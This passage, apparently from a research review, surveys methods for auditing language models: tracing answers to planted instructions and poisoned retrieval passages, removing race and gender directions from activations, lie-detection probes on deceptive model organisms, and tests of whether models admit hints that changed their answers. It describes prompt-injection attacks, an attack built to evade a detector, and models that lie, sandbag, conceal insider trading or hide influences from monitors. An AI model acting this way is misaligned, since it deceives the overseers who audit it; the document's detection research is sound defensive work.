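RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules for each model and RuleFit between 1,096 and 2,489, far more than anyone would want to read. Ranking the rules by importance helps when one effect is dominant. For GPT-4o at the hardest level, RuleSHAP's top rule for length correctly linked uncommon, positive topics to longer explanations, and its importance score was 18 times that of the next rule. Several lower-ranked rules were narrower versions of it. A weaker bias could easily be among the other thousand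 rules, and an investigator who didn't know what to look for would have trouble recognising it.

The experiment was also easier for all the methods than a real audit would be, because the secret conditions used the same 11 ratings that the methods received. An auditor has to guess which properties to measure. If the model responds to a topic's association with a particular country and none of the ratings captures this, no rule based on those ratings can describe it.

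### Tracing an answer to a planted passage

Planted text is an easier target for attribution than a biased word because its effect is larger. Swapping the race in a comment changed Qwen3-4B's probabilities by 2.6 percentage points on average, whereas a successful planted instruction changes the whole answer. However, the instruction may be hard to find if it is hidden in a very long document. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had put hidden instructions in their papers, such as a demand for a positive review, to influence language models reviewing them.

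ContextCite, a method from 2024, applies LIME to whole passages and gives most of them a score of zero. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by searching in stages. To find five passages out of 200, it can split the text into ten groups of 20 and score each group with Shapley values and simpler methods. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats these steps until every group is a single passage.

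They tested these methods on two kinds of attack. In one, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in documents of more than 10,000 words, divided into 100-word passages. In the other, they added five passages of false information to a database from which the model retrieved 50 passages to answer a question. Each method had to return the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, later repeated the tests with a faster method.

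| Method | Passages with planted instructions found | Poisoned passages found | Seconds per answer, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 13% to 18% | 24% to 34% | 182 to 464 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 16% to 22% | 62% to 74% | 2 to 3 |
| ContextCite | 60% to 70% | 74% to 83% | 362 to 648 |
| Using one passage at a time | 77% to 83% | 75% to 87% | 4 to 5 |
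| TracLLM | 77% to 84% | 79% to 89% | 359 to 645 |
| AttnTrace | 78% to 85% | 89% to 96% | 19 to 44 |

*Ranges across three datasets for each attack, with Llama 3.1 8B.*

Removing one passage at a time fails because the five planted passages are redundant, like the cues in the loan example. Giving the model one passage at a time works much better, because each planted passage can produce the answer alone. The rates for planted instructions slightly understate how well the best methods did, because an instruction can run across two passages, which often left more than five to find. At least 96% of the passages AttnTrace returned contained part of an instruction.

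Using one passage at a time works poorly when an attack needs two passages. For example, one passage might attribute a false claim to an entertainment magazine, and another might contain an instruction to trust that magazine. Neither has much effect without the other. In a test of such pairs with GPT-4o mini, using one passage at a time found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the poisoned passages, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%.

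Wang, Zou and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage when the answer appears only if all of them are present, or when any one of them is enough to produce it. In both cases, the method must be allowed to return at least as many passages as are responsible. The proof does not cover attacks between these two cases, such as one that needs any two of three passages.

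AttnTrace needs far fewer runs because it uses attention weights. The attention mechanism gives each token j of the context a score βⱼ for its relevance to the next word, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = e^βⱼ / Σ e^βᵢ.

If m tokens have the same score, none can have an attention weight above 1/m, so an attacker who plants ten similar passages dilutes the attention each receives and makes them all harder to spot. AttnTrace counters this by running the model 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the passages. If five passages are planted, an average of two remain in each run, and each gets a larger weight. The method also counts only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage, because most words in an influential passage attract little attention.

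Attention performed better in these tests than the older disputes about it would suggest. Even a plain average of the attention weights found 63% to 64% of the passages with planted instructions and 75% to 87% of the poisoned ones. Wang, Geng and colleagues also designed an attack to evade AttnTrace and report that the method withstood it. They argue that two other tools, PromptLocate for planted instructions and RAGOrigin for poisoned databases, are each limited to one kind of attack.

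Asking the model to cite its sources is quick but finds few planted instructions, and an attacker can add an instruction to cite something else.

All these methods start from an answer already known to be wrong. They return five passages whether or not any text was planted, so on an untouched document all five would be false positives. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the affected passages, but only 24% of the passages it returned were affected. Tracing therefore has to be combined with a detector to show whether a document contains planted text. Wang, Geng and colleagues selected the most influential passages and checked only those for instructions, which made existing detectors more accurate on long documents.

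AttnTrace also needs access to the model's internals. If a closed model such as GPT-5 wrote the answer, Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest tracing it with an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. This can work for a blunt instruction that would influence almost any model, but it would be a poor way to look for bias, because the open model may not share the closed model's biases.

A high attribution score shows that a passage influenced the output, but not what its author intended. Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the model had used a joke from Reddit. TracLLM can find such a passage, but a reader still has to decide whether it is an attack, a joke or a reliable source.

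## Experiments with internal readings on demographic bias and lying

Researchers have tested whether a model's activations reveal two problems that may not show in the text. The model may respond to a race or gender that it has only inferred, or it may lie in words that an honest model would also use, such as "I do not know".

### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates for a job. They took real résumés from the information technology sector and varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters chose to interview Black and white candidates at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points.

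The gaps grew when the researchers added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

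Karvonen and Marks discovered these gaps by a counterfactual test. They used the activations to remove them. On a separate set of short, invented scenarios, they computed each group's average activation at every layer, r₊ and r₋, and took the difference between the two. They divided each number in it by its standard deviation, so that the most variable numbers did not dominate, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u, with a neutral midpoint

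b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).

As the model read a résumé, the software replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If activations score 8 on average along the race direction for one group and 2 for the other, the formula sets every activation's score to the midpoint, 5, and leaves the part of each activation at right angles to that direction unchanged. Setting the score to zero instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

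After this change, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

One test used anonymised résumés that mentioned the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the intervention reduced this gap too, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. So the race direction probably encodes something more general than the spelling of names, but it may also include other things that correlate with race in the invented scenarios, such as class.

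Reading the models' stated reasons would not have exposed the bias. Changing the candidate's race or gender flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged either attribute in those cases.

Other hiring experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models are biased. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any model it tested. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which stated candidates' demographic attributes explicitly, found that models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Training base models to be assistants had shifted their internal representation of disability toward lower odds of hiring, and their representations of race and gender toward higher odds. The conflict is unsurprising, since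 Karvonen and Marks found that a paragraph about the employer was enough to create a gap.

### Biased activations behind fair decisions

A model's activations can differ by an applicant's race even when its decisions do not. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved both groups at similar rates, but the average difference between the paired activations grew steadily from the first layer to the second-to-last.

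Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether this difference could affect decisions by steering the model with it. At some layers, steering reversed nearly all the decisions, but mostly in one direction. For example, pushing white applicants' activations toward the Black average could turn approvals into denials, while the opposite push on Black applicants had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the push on Black applicants had the larger effect.

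Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model that passes may still contain a bias that someone can exploit. Their steering experiment is weaker evidence that the model discriminates in ordinary use. They added 5 to 40 times the average difference to the activation. Changing the name on an application shifts the activation by only one times that difference, and doing so did not change the approval rates.

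Their experiments with prompts are more worrying for a lender. An attacking language model repeatedly rewrote the mortgage prompt until it produced a significant bias against Black applicants, although none of the rewritten prompts asked for one. The careers pages that Karvonen and Marks used also produced a bias, but it was unintended and favored Black applicants.

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the racial difference to particular features of a sparse autoencoder and could not.

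### Race features in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success finding such features. They ran two Gemma 2 models on hospital discharge summaries of patients who identified as Black or white, recorded the highest strength each SAE feature reached in each note, and trained a probe to predict race from these strengths. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one that responded to references to African Americans. Its strength alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter model.

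The researchers then looked at the passages that activated this feature most strongly. Some contained the words "African American", and others described conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Its label did not reflect these associations. Labels written for general text can be badly wrong when applied to hospital notes. For example, one feature was labeled as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

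Ahsan and Wallace next strengthened the feature artificially and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients instead changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than the size of either effect. The models named the patient's race when asked to, but never cited it in their explanations.

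Switching the feature off reduced bias in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes cut this to 64%, and switching off the feature cut it to 46%.

The approach mostly failed on real notes. The researchers either added a race to each note and asked whether the patient was at risk of a particular condition, or described a patient in pain and asked whether to offer medication. Race shifted the models' answers in all five combinations of model and task. For uterine fibroids, the larger model's logit for "yes", relative to "no", was 0.51 higher on average for Black patients, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 1.7. Switching off all nine race-related features reduced this gap by only 0.05. Switching off the race features had no effect on the gap in three of the five combinations.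 Simply instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five combinations but overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes the models spread race over many features and mix it with clinical concepts. If so, an investigator could not remove race without also removing medical information. This may be why Karvonen and Marks's method worked better. They changed a direction at every layer and token, and averaging over whole groups captures a difference in activations even if no single feature represents it. Ahsan and Wallace switched off a handful of features at one layer, and extending this to five layers did not help. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Their results on instructions also differ, since instructions failed in realistic hiring prompts but did better than SAEs on clinical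 notes.

### The first lie probes

Investigators can test for racial bias by changing a name and checking whether the model's output changes. Lying is harder to establish, because a false statement might be a mistake. Researchers usually count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, and they define its belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie.

In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. They gave a model each statement of fact twice, after instructing it to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

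Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation). The original paper also gave a catch rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the paper described using the scores of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on one of the datasets from 96% to 73.2%. The error did not affect the AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold.

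### Liars' Bench

The tests soon became more varied. In 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven datasets in Liars' Bench, all written by four open models. In some, a prompt encourages the model to lie. In others, the model lies unprompted, either to avoid giving dangerous help or because the researchers trained it to lie.

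Al Zami and colleagues compared the benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, with a probe they trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the model.

| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example whether it is human | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
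| Insider trading | Its own conduct | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows such an answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 | 0.52 |

*Six of the seven datasets.*

An AUROC of 0.12 means that the probe usually scored honest answers above lies, as Jayabahu's truth probe did with rivals. Reversing the scores would give 0.88, but an investigator would need some labelled lies to know to do this. Moving the probe to layer 40 solved the problem on that dataset but created a similar one for insider trading.

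Despite its AUROC of 0.94, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge at the benchmark's threshold, which is set so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions raise an alarm. The AUROC shows only that these lies generally scored higher than honest answers in the same dataset. They can all still fall below a threshold set on other text.

The activations do seem to contain the information needed to separate lies from honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on Mistral Small 24B. On the knowledge dataset, a standard probe trained on other data scored 0.14 at one depth and 0.13 at another. A probe trained on half of the knowledge dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half, though it may have learned topics peculiar to the dataset as well as signs of lying. More complex probes helped only occasionally. On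 Gemma 2 27B, SAE features worked about as well as the raw activations, so separating the activations into more interpretable parts did not solve the problem.

Labeling errors may explain some of the low scores. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check Llama's answers in the harm-pressure choice dataset. The second model's classifications differed from the labels for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers.

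### One probe or many

Natarajan and colleagues thought that a single probe might fail because there is more than one kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens the probes read. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the statements for 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

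They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The gain from matching varied widely. On questions from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to contradict answers they otherwise give, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On the convincing game, where the original probe already scored 0.984, matching added 0.001.

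The +0.108 overstates the improvement an investigator could expect. Natarajan and colleagues tried all the specialised probes on each dataset and reported the best one, which would give some improvement even if the differences between the probes were random. On invented examples, where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, the matching probe often beat the original. They recommend that an organisation decide which kinds of deception worry it and choose its probes accordingly, but this doesn't help with deception that nobody has anticipated.

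### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues tried to use role-play to find a more general direction. They had Llama answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor or a witness who feigns amnesia, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They took the difference between the average activations for the two groups as the direction, which required no labelled lies. This direction had an average AUROC of 0.899 on five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for the ordinary probe at the same layer.

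On the dataset of lies about hazardous knowledge, the role-play direction had an AUROC of 0.912. But 125 of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

The researchers therefore looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest denials. The role-play direction's AUROC fell to 0.721. For comparison, they scored 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5% exceeded 0.733. Random directions can do this well because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to lying.

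Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction for knowledge. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places. They followed every question with the same denial, so the wording of the reply could not cause the difference between the two average activations. This knowledge direction scored 0.793 on the identical denials, above nearly all the random directions. It also scored higher than them on Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen2.5 72B (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma 3 27B (0.585 against 0.622), for which the test had only 34 lies.

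This is some evidence that activations show whether a model has information that it denies having, but it is not conclusive, because the direction might instead respond to differences between the questions. An ordinary probe scored 0.779 on Llama's identical denials, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.793.

Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They compared characters such as a flatterer and a yes-man with a critic and a sceptic, none of them deceptive. Leaving out the hazardous-knowledge dataset, this direction detected lies slightly better than the one built from deceptive characters, with an average score of 0.936 against 0.917. Flattery and lying may therefore share something in the activations, though it might be only a manner of speaking. On the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the sycophancy direction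 scored 0.167. Al Zami and colleagues did not test whether it detects sycophantic answers to real users.

### How many alarms would be right

Al Zami and colleagues also measured the share of lies caught when the threshold was set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers. The role-play direction caught 47% of Llama's lies on average. None of the six detectors they compared did better on any of the four models.

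Suppose a company applies a detector this good to 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. It catches 47 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest replies, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

47 / (47 + 999) ≈ 4.5%.

The detector could still help decide which replies to check, because the 1,046 it flags would include 47 lies, compared with about one in 1,046 replies chosen at random. For half of the flagged replies to be lies at the same catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

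The setup in this example favors the method because the researchers set each threshold using honest answers from the dataset they were testing. A company monitoring new kinds of conversation might not have such answers.

### Models that may not believe what they deny

Prompted lies may differ from the lies that matter most, which come from models whose training gave them something to hide. Researchers study this second kind with model organisms, but Cooney and colleagues question whether existing model organisms are lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a lie detector is right not to flag the claim, and the experiment wrongly counts this as a missed lie.

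They reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. AuditBench's developers, for example, had checked the models' behaviour but not their beliefs. In an earlier gender-secret experiment, a model trained to believe that its user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations. Llama 3.3 70B, on which researchers have built many of these models, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Without special training, it falsely confessed to each of four AuditBench behaviours in response to 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions.

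Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models that reason before they answer. They removed training examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also tested some of the beliefs indirectly. For example, a model that believed its user was a woman used the feminine form "allée" when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

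They compared detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the early 2025 type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
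| Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

*Medians.*

The early type of probe classified trained lies little better than guessing, although it ranked them better than chance (AUROC 0.75). Part of the problem, as in Liars' Bench, was that the threshold had been set on ordinary conversation.

A language model judge that read the reasoning as well as the answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this judge, because the researchers had chosen training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge's task would be harder with a model whose reasoning did not reveal its beliefs.

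In a further experiment that helps explain the drops, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an untrained Qwen model keep the same gender secret. The early type of probe still performed at chance, so it failed on this kind of lie whether or not training had produced it. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 with the prompt, so training does seem to have weakened its signal.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies as the models became more capable. Cooney and colleagues still consider current methods far too weak to support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", though they think lie detectors could contribute to a broader audit.

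### Why probes fail on new lies

Experiments by Al Zami and colleagues support the view that probes often learn wording. The researchers built one direction solely from characters who deny or admit knowledge, and it detected denials rather than lies. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies about hazardous knowledge and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

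The same weakness can produce perfect scores. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, and the probe separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1. But every lie followed a prompt that began a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Because prompt type and lying were perfectly aliased, the probe could have learned to recognise the game, as Nyoma acknowledges.

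A related explanation is that the probes respond to style. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier work in which probes of the early 2025 type flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. Such probes may detect departures from plain factual answers, which are common in both lies and harmless stories.

Probes may also fail because their training text is artificial. Researchers usually write the model's statements for it, and its activations may differ from those it would have when composing a lie itself. Al Zami and colleagues instead trained a probe on lies and honest answers that Llama had written. It averaged an AUROC of 0.878 on the five datasets, against 0.778 for the probe trained on supplied statements. They also used about six times as many examples and more varied prompts, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gain. On identically worded denials, the new probe did worse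 than the old one (0.686 against 0.779).

Al Zami and colleagues found that training probes on several kinds of lies at once helped, as would be expected if the trouble is that lies come in different kinds. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on all the datasets except the one being tested averaged 0.850. But more variety does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the early type of probe on more varied instructions from Natarajan's team, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

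In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to keep a probe from learning the wrong thing by restricting its inputs. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's lies in role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the principal components of the training activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each of the top 100 components, they showed a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well it would generalize to other situations. They then trained the probe on the 19 highest-rated components.

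| Test | All activations | Components chosen by the language model | Components chosen with labelled test lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

*AUROC.*

The last column is a ceiling, since an investigator with labelled lies of the right kind could train on them directly. Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap to this ceiling for insider trading and 25% for sandbagging. The ceiling came from probes trained only on role-play, so the role-play data contained directions that carry over to other lies, but an ordinary probe put its weight on other directions. The results cover one model and one source of training lies.

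Al Zami and colleagues tested their repair, the sum of a role-play direction and a knowledge direction, on unseen model organisms and prompted liars from a lie-detection competition called Aletheia's Quest. It averaged 0.657 on the eight datasets they could use, which would have placed it 16th of 30. An ordinary probe averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth. The winner of the track that allowed access to activations asked the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

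## Experiments on the reasons a model states

Users can ask a chatbot for its reasons without access to its activations or probabilities. Researchers can test whether those reasons are faithful by introducing an influence on the answer or looking for an existing one.

### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly. A researcher asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. The admission rate is

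(changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all changed answers).

If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the admission rate is 25%.

This design goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added features to their prompts, such as a suggested answer. The features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the added features in their reasoning. On questions about social stereotypes, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without citing the feature that had led to it.

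In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave hints to 11 newer models in December 2025. The questions came from MMLU, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints cited a user's opinion, and others imitated a system tag that marked an option as verified. In a second condition, Mehta also told the models in the prompt that researchers were monitoring their reasoning.

| Model | Mentions the hint | Mentions it when told of monitoring |
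|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Sonar Reasoning | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| All 11 models | 20.7% | 21.8% |

*Shares of all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint.*

These figures include trials in which the hint changed nothing, so they are not admission rates as defined above. A model that ignores a hint has no influence to report, so GPT-5.2's 2.0% could mean that it concealed its use of the hints or that it answered the questions without them.

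After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and it said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. The evidence for this is weak, because a model can reread the question when asked and find the hint then.

Telling the models in advance to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%. But accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the hints 23.7 points more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Some of those reports may have been denials, since the software counted any response containing a word such as "hint", including "I see no hints".

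Mehta also compared seven kinds of hint. Models followed appeals to a user's belief most often, choosing the suggested wrong answer 45.5% of the time. They mentioned these hints in 43.6% of trials, compared with 71.8% for appeals to an authority such as a textbook.

Hint tests may become less useful as models improve, because a model that never follows a hint produces no changed answers to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They point out that Anthropic, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. Mehta's 45.5% suggests that some hints still worked in late 2025, although the models would have chosen some of those wrong answers anyway.

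### Searching for biases that nobody planted

A model that omits a planted hint might still be open about the things that affect its ordinary decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unverbalised biases in those decisions with an automated procedure:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers, so they cannot influence its guesses.
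2. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. A judge model then discards attributes whose edits change too much else. It discarded 42% of them.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If its reasoning cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of responses, the procedure drops that attribute.
4. The tested model decides on pairs of edited applications, starting with about 200 pairs and doubling the number at each stage. The procedure drops an attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, or if the effect is very unlikely to reach significance.
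5. McNemar's test determines whether the remaining attributes had a significant effect.

For the sets of flips in each direction, D⁺ and D⁻, the usual statistic in McNemar's test is

χ² = (|D⁺| − |D⁻|)² / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|).

A large value is evidence of bias, but a search that tests 100 harmless attributes at the usual 5% level would flag about five of them. The procedure therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of attributes tested. With 100 attributes, each would need a p-value below 0.0005. The threshold is even stricter at early stages, so that checking the results repeatedly does not add false alarms.

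Arcuschin and colleagues applied the procedure to seven models and three tasks: 1,336 hiring decisions, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, they found unverbalised biases favouring women in five models and candidates with Black-sounding names in five. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 in Karvonen and Marks's work on the same résumés, as cited by Arcuschin and colleagues. Every gender bias they found in the three tasks favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group.

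They also found biases that earlier studies had not listed. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description had no language requirement. Two Gemma 3 models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

To test the procedure, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise particular attributes, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all of the open ones. However, it can only find biases that the language model proposes, and repeated runs on the same task did not always find the same ones. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real.

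### How much the reasoning left out

The bias toward minority religions in loan approvals met the criteria for an unverbalised bias only in Claude Sonnet 4, because the other six models cited religion too often in their reasoning. The models' reasoning also mentioned many other attributes that affected their decisions, such as how close a candidate lived to the job. The procedure excluded about 97% of the attributes proposed for QwQ-32B on the loan task because the model's reasoning cited them.

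A model can cite an attribute without stating that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' likely race or religion, and in the loan task it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal like this as a citation, so their procedure could miss a model that mentions race, calls it irrelevant and uses it anyway. It could also miss a model that cites a stand-in for race, such as an activity associated with one group.

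Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped loan decisions, partly because some decisions flipped by chance. The published p-value implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 toward the minority religion and 130 the other way. If random variation caused about 130 flips in each direction, religion caused only about 90, or a quarter of the total. A perfectly faithful model might then cite religion in only a quarter of the flipped decisions, which is below the 30% threshold. Claude cited it about half as often as such a model would, so by this estimate its reasoning omitted religion in at least half of the decisions that religion changed.

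This calculation is rough, but it shows a weakness in applying one threshold to every model. If a model's answers vary a lot at random, the procedure could label a bias unverbalised even though the model mentions it in its reasoning whenever it affects the answer.

The researchers also applied their method to the setups of earlier bias studies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, four of six significant biases were unverbalised, and in the setup from a study of anti-Muslim bias, five of seven were. Training a model to reason did not seem to reduce unverbalised biases, as QwQ-32B had the same number on the loan task as a related model without that training.

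### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues argue that searching for omissions is a poor way to judge how useful explanations are overall. In their view, a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's output states that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age and chest pain, that explanation should help a reader predict the model's answer for a younger patient.

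They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions based on real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a related question, drawn from the same data and differing in at most two details. They did this once with the explanation and once without. The measure of success, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers:

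NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped the predictors, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The result held when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. This randomness alone would have limited Qwen3-32B's NSG to 77.8%, but its actual NSG was 35.6%.

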